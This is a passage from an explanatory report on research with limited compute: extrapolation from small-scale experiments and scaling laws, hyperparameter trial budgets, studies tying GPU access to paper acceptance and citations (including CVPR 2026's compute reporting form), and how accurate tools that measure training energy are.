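Here L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOPs. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer adds. α describes how far above L∞ the loss starts, and γ describes how fast it falls towards L∞.

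Suppose two methods both have an irreducible loss of 2. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs the first has a loss of 3.0 and the second 3.1, so a test at that scale alone favours the first. For every tenfold increase in computation, the part of the loss above 2 shrinks by 10% for the first method and by 20% for the second. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the losses are 2.90 and 2.88, and at 10²⁰ they are 2.81 and 2.70. Small experiments at all three scales would show the second method overtaking the first.

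Scaling laws have had real successes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. The paper adds that such predictions work best for loss and when the rest of the training recipe stays the same. Several teams have found that a scaling law for model and dataset size stops holding when the mix of training data changes.

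The best-known case of small-scale results misleading researchers concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss follows power laws over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with larger models and a more careful set-up, and found that the two should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla performed better because it had four times as much data. By then, developers had trained several very large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, including how to count parameters and whether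 to tune hyperparameters separately at each size.

A scaling law can also fit well and still be too imprecise for comparing optimisers. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of up to 60 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to about ten times larger with a typical error of 5%. That is useful for planning a training run. But if a 2% difference in loss can correspond to 40% more computation, a 5% error can correspond to more than double the computation. Two optimisers whose computation differs by a factor of 1.4 would then be indistinguishable unless the errors in their curves cancelled.

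Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the error to estimates of irreducible loss. They fitted the same law several times to independent sets of runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out because these estimates varied widely. Small models' losses are still far above the irreducible level, so the runs provide little information about it. Extrapolating by a factor of about ten in model size worked well, but the researchers advise against choosing a method because its curve is lowest at a size far beyond the data.

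In *DataDecide*, eight ways of fitting a scaling law picked the right data no more often than a single small test that used the same amount of computation. A single test can use all the computation on one larger model, while a curve divides it among several small ones and then magnifies their errors. Magnusson and colleagues also infer that the datasets changed rank relatively rarely as models grew. A curve is therefore much more useful to a small laboratory for checking whether a dataset's advantage is growing or shrinking within the tested range than for forecasting the performance of a model a thousand times larger.

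### Architecture

Gains from changing a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, have often failed to carry over to other settings. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) re-tested many published changes to the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one changed with size.

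Vision models show a similar pattern as training increases. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measures how closely the internal activity of these models matches the brain's. CORnet-S, a design inspired by biology, matches well after very little training, while vision transformers lag. The gap narrows with more training, and the transformers can overtake CORnet-S. A laboratory with enough compute for only short runs would see a large difference between architectures that mostly disappears later.

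Careful small experiments can still answer some architectural questions. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range. The original transformer of 2017 had them after each block of calculations. Researchers moved them in front of each block in 2018, but a 2019 study still found the old position better for translation with plenty of data, and the new one became standard only in 2020. Lourie and colleagues compared the two positions on models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 random choices of hyperparameters for each. Models with the newer position were easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes tested.

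Lourie and colleagues' extrapolated curves were less clear. The old position eventually wins, at sizes far beyond the data, if each position has its own irreducible loss, but the new one stays ahead if both share the same irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues sensibly trusted the results near the data, though they also knew the accepted answer before they started. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion parameters. When data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of that size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

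*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for academic laboratories. Researchers train the new architecture and an established one on the same data at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and compare the fitted curves. They then train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens to check that the gain persists with longer training. In the smallest version, with one run per budget, the largest run takes about 70% of the computation for the curve, so the four smaller runs add little computation. The final check takes nearly seven times as much computation as the whole curve. At the speeds Khandelwal and colleagues measured, the check would take roughly ten days on four A100s, which is within reach of a typical academic laboratory if nothing goes wrong.

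### Too few trials

Even a laboratory with no interest in large models can draw the wrong conclusion from too few trials. A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters. Researchers usually run several and report the best score, so a method can score higher because it is better or because researchers tried more settings for it.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials. Imagine many laboratories that each run n trials with hyperparameters chosen at random, and each keep their best score. The expected best is the average of those scores:

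Expected best of n trials = the sum, over every possible score v, of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

V is the score of a single trial. The chance that all n trials score v or less is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Take a method A that always scores 80, and a method B that scores 90 one time in ten and 70 otherwise. All n trials of B score 70 with probability 0.9ⁿ, and at least one scores 90 with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The expected best for B is therefore:

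70 × 0.9ⁿ + 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 70 + 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Trials of each method | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 75.4 |
| 6 | 80 | 79.4 |
| 7 | 80 | 80.4 |
| 10 | 80 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 87.6 |

On average, A leads with up to six trials and B with seven or more, so which one is better depends on how many trials a laboratory can run. A paper that reported only the best scores, 80 and 90, would not show a reader limited to five trials that A is the better choice. Individual results also vary considerably by chance around these averages. With seven trials, a laboratory has a 48% chance of never seeing B score 90, and it needs 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

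Researchers can estimate the whole curve from trials they have already run by replacing each probability with the fraction of trials that reached the score. The method requires random search, so it does not apply if researchers choose each setting based on earlier results, as most people do when they tune by hand. It also cannot forecast results for more trials than they ran.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. If B is run ten times and scores 90 once and 70 the other nine times, the formula gives an expected best of 78.2 for five trials, because it allows the same run to be drawn more than once. Averaging the best score over every possible group of five different runs removes the bias and gives 80, since half of those groups contain the run that scored 90. With this few runs, the choice of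 estimator can determine whether B appears to trail A or tie with it. The correction does not weaken the case for reporting a curve.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real experiments. In one task, sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected best result than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials. With more trials, the network led. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of trials also favours the slower one. A run of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU and a run of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so equal time would allow 25 times as many trials of logistic regression.

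A second experiment compared three ways of giving a classifier information about words. A simple table of word representations, GloVe, was best for budgets under two hours. Features from a pre-trained language model, ELMo, were best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning ELMo was best for longer budgets, such as ten days. An earlier paper had recommended using ELMo without fine-tuning, which is good advice only for the middle range of budgets.

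The expected-best curve can also give a rough estimate of unreported tuning. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days, before the expected best matched the published score. The original paper did not describe its tuning. The BiDAF team may have relied on experience and needed fewer runs, so 18 GPU-days indicates what a newcomer would need and may overstate what the team used.

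Authors have more reason to tune their own method than the one they compare it with. In 2019, the developers of the LAMB optimiser reported that it beat Adam at training BERT with very large batches. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), other researchers tuned Adam properly and reached a loss of 1.277 at a batch size of 32,768, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

Small models need more hyperparameter trials than large ones, which makes the problem worse for small laboratories. Lourie and colleagues chose hyperparameters at random and measured how often the loss came close to the best achievable. It did in 7.9% of trials at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would therefore need 37 trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger to have a 95% chance of at least one such result.

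Testing too few hyperparameter choices may explain why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable in small models. With 4 choices at each model size, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law. It was too noisy to estimate with 16, visible but inaccurate when extrapolated with 64, and accurate only with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so a search of that size is feasible for many academic laboratories. The approach is less useful for choosing training data, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

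### What a small laboratory may claim

Small runs alone cannot prove that a result holds for large models. König and colleagues point out that someone has to check the result at a larger size, and that until then a scaling law is itself a claim about models nobody has tested. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, so smaller models cannot show how a method affects them.

Many worthwhile claims don't require extrapolating to larger models. A counterexample at 100 million parameters disproves the claim that a method always helps. A result about small models is useful to anyone who plans to run them, for example on a phone.

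When extrapolating from small models to large ones, the direction of an effect is usually a safer claim than its size. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) compares two sets of training data meant to teach language models which of two things causes the other. One set led models to reverse cause and effect more often than the other did, both at 25 million and at 1 billion parameters. But the measured effects were two to four times smaller in the larger models. Of the 17 cases that the small model reversed, the large one reversed 6, about as many as expected by chance. A paper based only on the small model could reasonably have predicted the direction of the effect, but it could not have reliably predicted which cases the large model would reverse.

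Dodge and colleagues give a rule for comparing methods with unequal tuning, and it often favours small laboratories. If a method with few trials beats one with many, the result stands, because more trials could only improve the winner. If the method with many trials wins, the cause may be the method or the tuning, and the results don't show which. If both had the same number of trials, the claim holds for that number. Even then, the comparison may not be entirely fair, since researchers already know good settings for familiar methods.

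*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) is a good example of how to describe the limits of a small-scale study. It examines why small language models that use software tools repeat a command they have just seen fail. The effect weakened as model size increased in every family tested. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, which the authors say was what fitted in memory and finished in the time available. They decline to estimate the size at which the effect would disappear, because it lies outside the range they measured. As the first follow-up, they suggest testing at 8 billion parameters, and they supply a test that needs only a few hundred model runs on short inputs.

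A paper on a new optimiser might likewise report that the optimiser needed 30% less computation than AdamW at 70 million parameters and 10% less at 400 million, after 40 random trials of each optimiser at each size. It might also report that larger models did not fit on the laboratory's GPUs. It should add that the saving shrank as the models grew. The title and abstract should also give the range of sizes, because claiming that the optimiser "makes language models cheaper to train" would go well beyond those results.

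## Studies of published papers: hardware, acceptance and citations

Researchers with few GPUs may also find it harder to get their work published and cited. The evidence comes from foundation-model papers of 2022 to 2024, language-processing papers of 2020 to 2025, and a form that authors had to submit to a large computer-vision conference in 2026. In each case, papers with more hardware did better on average. The difference in citations is small, the size of the difference in acceptance is unclear, and nobody has shown that hardware causes either.

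### How many papers state their hardware

Hao and colleagues began with 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, while ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and COLM specialise in language. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "foundation model", which means a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. This gave 5,889 accepted papers. They added 751 papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, then removed 123 of these that had later appeared at another of the conferences. The result is the total of 6,517 in their abstract. (Their main text mentions 613 rejected or withdrawn papers, but the subtraction leaves 628.)

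The collection omits journals, workshops and specialist vision conferences, and 86% of its papers are about language. It is also weighted towards 2024, because foundation-model papers grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

About 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs were used, 24% the type of GPU and 13% the inference time. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted this information from the PDFs, and it is hard to tell how much it missed. Hao and colleagues checked it on 312 papers whose first authors had answered their survey, and write that two researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 of these papers, while the model extracted it from only 116. But authors had given the number in the survey for 288 papers, and 288 minus 116 is exactly 172. The same is true of the figures for GPU types and GPU-hours. The 172 is therefore probably the number of papers in which the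 information was missing, and the check does not show how accurate the model was.

The number of GPUs stated in a paper can be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number in the PDF with the author's own answer. In 65 cases (46%) the author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, in 21 (15%) fewer, and in 54 (39%) the same number. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the paper. Others had used several set-ups and described only the one they used for most of the experiments. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from universities, who received a $20 gift card. The comparison covers only the number of GPUs, so it does not show how many GPU-hours the papers omitted.

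*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Chen, Bao and colleagues, which appeared in August 2026, is a larger study with a clearer check of its extraction. It covers 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, published from 2020 to 2025. The team used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to extract the model and number of GPUs from each paper, and tested it on 400 papers that people had annotated. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented entries, was 0.88 out of 1 when both the GPU model and the number had to match. People found the task difficult too, and two annotators agreed on the number of GPUs in 87.5% of the 120 papers they both read.

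The share of papers giving both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Over the whole period it was 38.5%, or 5,360 papers. That is more than twice the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues found for the number of GPUs alone, even though the two collections share three conferences and three years. Differences in extraction probably explain much of the gap. For example, Hao and colleagues gave their model a list of GPU types that did not include the H100. Many foundation-model papers also rely on closed models, so their authors may have no GPUs to report. The 38.5% figure is better supported, and closer to the 40% of NeurIPS 2025 papers that McGinness and colleagues found made some statement of compute. Statements about energy or emissions are much rarer.

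Both studies found that typical papers use little hardware. In Hao and colleagues' collection, the median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters. In 2025, the median language-processing paper listed GPUs with a combined top speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, the rated speed of four A100s. That was about 14 times the 2020 figure of 91 trillion. Most of the increase came from newer GPUs and from more papers with three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count listed nine or more.

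### Citations

To compare papers, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by the rated top speed of each and called the result capability. For example, eight A100s, at 312 trillion operations per second each, have a capability of 2,496 trillion operations per second. Where a paper listed several set-ups, the researchers used the one with the highest capability.

Two teams can have the same capability but consume very different amounts of computing. Running eight A100s for an hour uses 8 GPU-hours, while running them for 30 days uses 5,760. The measure also ignores how busy the GPUs were and how many trial runs the authors made. If authors used only a closed model through a paid service, their paper has no capability figure, however much computing the provider did for them. Chen and colleagues could not measure consumption instead, because only 92 of the 240 papers they inspected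 that named GPUs gave some indication of it, in forms too varied to compare.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware capability had 84% to 90% of the total. The same papers received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. These figures do not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that hardware is far more concentrated than scholarly impact. The researchers chose the top fifth by capability, so those papers were bound to have a large share of it. Citations are also concentrated, though largely in other papers. In Hao and colleagues' collection, papers had a mean of 40 citations and a median of 8.

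A better comparison is with 20%, the share of citations that the top fifth of papers would receive if capability and citations were unrelated. The best-equipped papers received 1.35 to 1.6 times that share. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth from their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Some of this advantage could come from working on popular topics or in large teams. Chen and colleagues therefore used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They ranked 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 by citations, comparing each paper only with others on the same topic from the same year. They left out later papers, which had less time to collect citations. The regression controlled for conference, year, topic, team size and number of organisations involved.

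Ten times as much capability went with a rank 3.5 percentile points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.8. An average paper would move from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding capability to the regression raised R² by 0.0042. R² measures how well a model's predictions fit the data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

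R² is 0 if the model does no better than predicting the average rank for every paper, and 1 if it predicts every rank exactly. An increase of 0.0042 means that capability accounted for a further 0.42% of the variation in rank. Percentile ranks have a standard deviation of about 28.9 points, so if capability were the only information in the model, an R² of 0.0042 would reduce the typical error from 28.9 points to 28.8. Knowing which GPUs a paper lists therefore barely helps to predict its citations.

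Compute may matter even if R² is small. A few percentile points may be important to a researcher, although ideas and luck make a far larger difference to any single paper. Capability is also only a rough proxy for the compute actually used, and such errors usually make an association look weaker than it is.

The size of the association depends on how one measures success:

| Outcome | Change with ten times the capability | Increase in R² |
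|---|---|---|
| Citation rank within topic and year | +3.5 percentile points | 0.0042 |
| Citation rank according to OpenAlex | +1.3 percentile points (not significant) | 0.0009 |
| Citations plus one, on a logarithmic scale | +18.8% | 0.0052 |
| Expected number of citations | +61.2% | Not given |
| Chance of being in the most cited tenth | +3.8 percentage points | 0.0043 |
| Chance of an award | +0.9 percentage points (not significant) | 0.0011 |

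OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, ranks papers within fields that it defines itself. On that ranking, the association is about a third as large and might be zero. The 61.2% figure is much larger than the others, probably because it is based on the number of citations, so the most cited papers affect it more. Much of the association may therefore come from a few very successful papers that used a lot of hardware.

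Chen and colleagues also analysed the number of GPUs separately from their age. Having ten times as many GPUs was associated with a citation rank 4.6 points higher and 1.7 times the odds of an award. Newer GPUs were associated with a rank 4.2 points higher but no clear difference in awards. In Hao and colleagues' data, by contrast, the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, and total speed correlated more strongly. Their analysis is less reliable on this point because they describe no adjustment for a paper's topic or age. They counted citations in March 2025, when papers from NeurIPS 2024 were three months old and some others had been out for almost three years.

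### Acceptance

Chen and colleagues studied only accepted papers, so their data cannot show whether hardware helps a paper get accepted. Hao and colleagues could include rejected papers from only one of their eight conferences, ICLR, because the others do not publish them. On average, the rejected papers had fewer GPUs, less total speed and smaller teams, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. A few very large clusters can create a difference between averages, so the distributions are better evidence about ordinary papers.

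The comparison has other weaknesses. Nearly all the rejected papers date from 2024, and removing the 123 that later got into another conference took out some of the better ones. The data do not support Hao and colleagues' statement in their introduction that greater GPU access is associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. Their paper also cites an earlier analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022, in which review scores were related mainly to how novel and clear reviewers found the work.

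CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, collected much better data on rejected papers. It received 16,092 submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted about a quarter of them. CVPR required a Compute Reporting Form with every submission, so the data cover accepted and rejected papers alike. The form has five sections:

- Section 1 (required): the hardware, which takes about five minutes to describe together with Section 5.
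- Section 2 (optional): the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest method it is compared with.
- Section 3 (optional): the total development compute, including failed attempts.
- Section 4 (optional): anonymised logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.
- Section 5 (required): the authors' confirmation, with space for comments.

The form was compulsory, but its data may still be incomplete. Authors who could not or did not want to disclose their hardware could explain why in the comments, and CVPR accepted commercial secrecy as a reason. Companies with the largest clusters may have had the most reason to decline. CVPR also allowed estimates, and it told authors with several kinds of hardware to enter only the main one in Section 1. The required part describes the equipment, like the capability measure of Chen and colleagues, and only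 the optional parts describe how much computation the authors used.

CVPR offered awards to encourage authors to complete the optional sections. Papers with Sections 1 to 3 complete could receive an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star", both for efficiency. The committee compared papers on similar tasks, using measures such as the compute used per improvement in performance. A third award, "Compute Transparency Champion", was for high-quality logs and required all five sections. TokenTrace, a paper by researchers at DECaDE, a British research centre, and their collaborators, was one winner. The awards probably make the optional data less representative, since researchers with efficient papers had more to gain from supplying it.

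A separate committee handled the forms. According to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*, its chairs included Roy Schwartz, a co-author of the article that proposed Green AI, and Emma Strubell, a co-author of the Olmo 3 energy study. Neither reviewers nor the area chairs who supervise them saw the forms. CVPR gave access to the programme chairs, who oversee the whole selection, but promised that the data would not affect decisions. Reviewers could still learn about the hardware if the authors described it in the paper. Authors completed the form before they knew the decision, so acceptance could not have influenced their answers.

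CVPR planned to present highlights of the data at the conference in June 2026 and publish a full report afterwards. An attendee's newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), reports the main result from June, that acceptance "correlated strongly" with a higher GPU count. The newsletter doesn't include a correlation coefficient or the acceptance rates of papers with few and many GPUs, so "strongly" is hard to interpret. With 16,092 submissions, a gap of two percentage points in acceptance between the better-equipped and worse-equipped halves would be statistically significant but would matter little to most authors.

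The newsletter's author also noticed that almost all the award-winning papers involved industry. At least one exception was ChordEdit, which received an honourable mention for best student paper. According to Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a report on the opening ceremony in the Chinese technology press, a team led by undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology ran experiments for the paper on old Titan graphics cards. Its image-editing method needs no training, so old cards were less of a handicap than they would have been for training a large model.

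The CVPR result appears to conflict with the very similar distributions at ICLR, but the two conferences may simply differ. The most common subject at CVPR was image and video generation, which often involves training large models, while about half the papers that Hao and colleagues collected concern inference. Their ICLR comparison also includes only papers whose GPUs their model could identify. The CVPR data cover far more submissions, so they are the better evidence of an association, at least in computer vision.

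### Why papers with more GPUs might do better

The newsletter's author attributes the CVPR result mainly to the number of experiments. A team that can test more ideas is more likely to find one that works, just as running more hyperparameter trials improves the best result. If so, the hardware itself makes a difference, and extra GPUs would help a small laboratory in the same way. But some of the extra trials may only tune a method more thoroughly than its rivals, in which case reviewers are partly rewarding the tuning.

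The survey by Hao and colleagues fits this explanation, since some authors said they had used their additional GPUs for experiments that never reached the paper. It does not show that those experiments improved anyone's chances of acceptance. Section 3 of the CVPR form could provide a better test. If the explanation is right, then among papers whose final models needed similar compute, those that used much more compute in development should have a higher acceptance rate. However, only volunteers completed Section 3, which weakens such a test.

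Hardware can also help after submission. Reviewers often ask for more experiments, and nearly a third of the researchers surveyed by Lee and colleagues had received requests they lacked the resources to meet. A team with spare GPUs can run these experiments before the decision.

Researchers at richer institutions may also have more experienced co-authors, more help with writing and better-known names, all of which could bring acceptances or citations regardless of GPUs. Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation on 2,077 papers. Before adjusting for reputation, they found that ten times the capability was associated with a citation rank 3.1 points higher. The difference fell to 2.7 points after they adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the institutions' visibility and the pattern of collaboration. Measured reputation therefore explains only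 about an eighth of the association. However, these measures are crude and leave out money, staff and good advice, and the test covers only citations among accepted papers. In the ICLR data, accepted papers had larger teams as well as more GPUs, so the effects of staff and hardware are hard to separate.

Topic choice probably explains part of any simple comparison. Chen and colleagues found high capability in papers on AI agents, code and language modelling, and low capability in papers on syntax and sentiment. If reviewers and readers prefer the first group, its papers will do better whatever hardware they use. Differences between topics cannot explain the whole citation result, because Chen and colleagues ranked papers within 29 topics. But each topic is broad; in language modelling, one team may train a new model while another analyses an existing one, and the new model may attract citations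 because other researchers use it. Adjusting for the release of materials such as code or data reduced the association only from 2.7 to 2.65 points, so sharing them does not seem to be the main reason. Comparing CVPR papers within each subject would show how much of the correlation remains there.

The head of a laboratory is also likely to give more GPUs to a project that is already going well, and that project might have succeeded with fewer. Hardware and success would then be correlated even if the additional GPUs contributed nothing.

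The conferences' own selection makes the citation results harder to interpret. Imagine 400 submissions, divided equally into four groups by the strength of the idea and the number of GPUs. The acceptance rates here are invented:

| Submissions | Many GPUs | Few GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a strong idea | 50 accepted | 30 accepted |
| 100 with a weak idea | 20 accepted | 0 accepted |

The conference accepts 35% of the submissions with many GPUs and 15% of those with few. But all the accepted papers with few GPUs have strong ideas, compared with 71% of those with many. If readers cite papers for their ideas, the accepted papers with few GPUs will receive more citations on average. Hardware could therefore strongly affect acceptance and still show little or no relation to citations among published papers. The weak association that Chen and colleagues found is consistent with a strong correlation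 at CVPR, and it may understate the disadvantage of having few GPUs.

Following both accepted and rejected CVPR submissions for several years would help, but CVPR promised to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference, in December 2026. Such a study also couldn't rule out other differences between well-equipped teams and the rest. A lottery would give a clearer answer. If a public programme such as NAIRR had more qualified applicants than it had GPUs for, it could choose among them at random. Any later difference in acceptance or citations between winners and losers, beyond what chance would produce, would then be an effect of the hardware.

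## Tests of measuring tools: how accurate a reported energy figure is

Researchers can work out energy use by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the hours it ran, using software that reads the processors' sensors, or putting a meter between the machine and the socket. The results can differ widely. *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) reports 4.80 kWh from rated power, 1.69 kWh from software and 2.10 kWh from a meter for the same two-hour training run.

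### What each method measures

Estimating energy from rated power requires only the running time, so researchers can do it long after an experiment. The ML Emissions Calculator, a popular web form, uses the GPU's rated power and doesn't account for the rest of the machine or how busy the GPU was. In the two-hour run, the server's eight GPUs were only 14% busy on average, which is why the estimate was more than double the metered energy.

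CodeCarbon, the best-known measuring software, is a library that an author adds to a Python program. It reads Nvidia GPUs through NVML, the Nvidia library behind the nvidia-smi command, and Intel central processors through RAPL, their built-in energy counters. By default it reads power every 15 seconds, multiplies each reading by the interval and adds up the results. Few machines have sensors for other components, so CodeCarbon has estimated memory's power use from its size, at 3 watts per 8 GB, and it leaves out fans, the motherboard and losses in the power supply. CarbonTracker, Eco2AI and experiment-impact-tracker work in a similar way but differ in which components they read and which they estimate.

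A socket meter measures all the electricity a machine draws, including fans and conversion losses. It cannot show how much each component or each user's job consumed, and it does not include the building's cooling.

### Fifty models on one workstation

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared all three methods on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and a high-end Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The test ran inference on 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and on 20 language models for 15 minutes each. The models ranged from about 2 million to about 23 billion parameters. Fischer repeated every run three times. The socket meter had no data connection, so a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each run, and a program read the digits.

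CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20% to 30% too low. To correct them on this machine, an author would have to multiply them by 1.25 to 1.43.

The estimates from rated power assumed a constant 300 watts. They were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, and were close only for medium-sized models. The highest draw at the socket was 534 watts, for the language model Magistral. Fischer took the 300 watts from the ML Emissions Calculator, but Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450. Using the correct rating would have improved the estimates for large models, leaving Magistral's only about 16% too low, but worsened those for small models, raising the largest overestimate from 40% to about 110%.

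Fischer also ran the image classifiers on the central processor alone. For nearly all of them, the errors of both estimates were more than ten times as large as on the GPU. These errors are in joules per 1,000 images, and a central processor usually takes far longer than a GPU to classify the same images. Part of the increase therefore comes from the extra energy used, and the percentage error may have grown much less.

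### Why CodeCarbon did better on other machines

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues used wattmeters to measure the energy use of three machines. On each machine they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, which took about a minute, and a larger network to remove noise from images, which took between one and two hours. The table gives the share of the metered energy that each tool reported, before any allowance for cooling.

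| Machine | Run | CodeCarbon | CarbonTracker | Eco2AI | Experiment-impact-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, 8 V100 GPUs | Short | 96% | 66% | 55% | 13% |
| Server, 8 V100 GPUs | Long | 80% | 64% | 60% | 63% |
| Server, 3 Titan Xp GPUs | Short | 102% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| Server, 3 Titan Xp GPUs | Long | 95% | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Desktop, 1 Titan V GPU | Short | 85% | 65% | 52% | Did not run |
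| Desktop, 1 Titan V GPU | Long | 88% | 85% | 68% | Did not run |

The long runs are better evidence because the meters on the smaller server and the desktop recorded only once a minute, so each took a single reading during the short run. Eco2AI and experiment-impact-tracker try to isolate one program's consumption, so their figures should be lower than a meter's.

CodeCarbon's good results on the V100 server depend heavily on its estimate for memory. The server has 512 GB, for which the rule gives about 190 watts regardless of memory activity. In "process" mode, CodeCarbon counts only the memory that the author's program uses. In that mode it reported 68% of the metered energy for the short run and 66% for the long one, slightly worse than in Fischer's test.

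In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a more extreme form. They connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100 GPUs and 2,000 GB of memory. CodeCarbon estimated that the memory drew 750 watts, but it drew 12. CodeCarbon also left out the parts of the server that no sensor covers, which drew 783 watts when idle and 941 under heavy load. The two errors nearly cancelled, so CodeCarbon's total was only about 10% too low.

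CodeCarbon's memory estimate makes up for less of the missing power on a machine with less memory. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs and 256 GB of memory while a language model worked through programming tasks. The server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs used 785 watts, the central processors 333 and the memory 14, which leaves 274 for fans, power conversion and other parts. Software that read all the sensors correctly would miss about 20% of the total, the low end of Fischer's range. With CodeCarbon's rule for memory, it would miss about 14%. Reading only the GPUs would miss 44%. Luo and colleagues took the total from the server's management controller and had no external meter to check it.

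Tracking mode matters much less on a desktop, which has less memory. On the desktop Bouza Heguerte and colleagues used, switching modes changed the long run's figure only from 0.35 to 0.34 kWh. The wider gap in Fischer's test more likely comes from the hardware, because the workstation drew far more power, and conversion losses and fan speeds both rise with load.

No single correction factor suits every machine. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers two Nvidia chips that combine a GPU with a central processor. The small GB10's whole package used 1.69 times the energy of its GPU, while the much larger GH200's whole module used 1.125 times the energy of its GPU and GPU memory. Neither figure includes fans, storage or the power supply.

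### Gaps in the GPU's own readings

All these programs rely on sensors inside the GPU, which have their own errors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that alternated between heavy work and idling at a chosen rate. When they had physical access to a card, they also measured the current from the power supply 5,000 times a second.

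On A100 and H100 GPUs, the power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only 25 milliseconds of that time. If a program alternates between heavy and light steps about ten times a second, the readings may cover mostly heavy steps or mostly light ones. In one test on an A100, readings for the same repeated calculation ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

Nvidia changed the readings in 2023, around version 530 of its driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. Later versions offer an "instant" and an "average" reading, with the average as the default. On the H100, the instant reading still covers 25 milliseconds in every 100, while the average covers a full second. Yang and colleagues describe the average as a running mean of the instant values, so it may be based on the same partial samples. On the A100, the window was 25 milliseconds in every driver version. On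 most other cards of the A100's generation, the default reading covered one second in older drivers, a tenth of a second in version 530 and one second again afterwards. Two authors using the same card and command but different driver versions could therefore have recorded readings covering different lengths of time.

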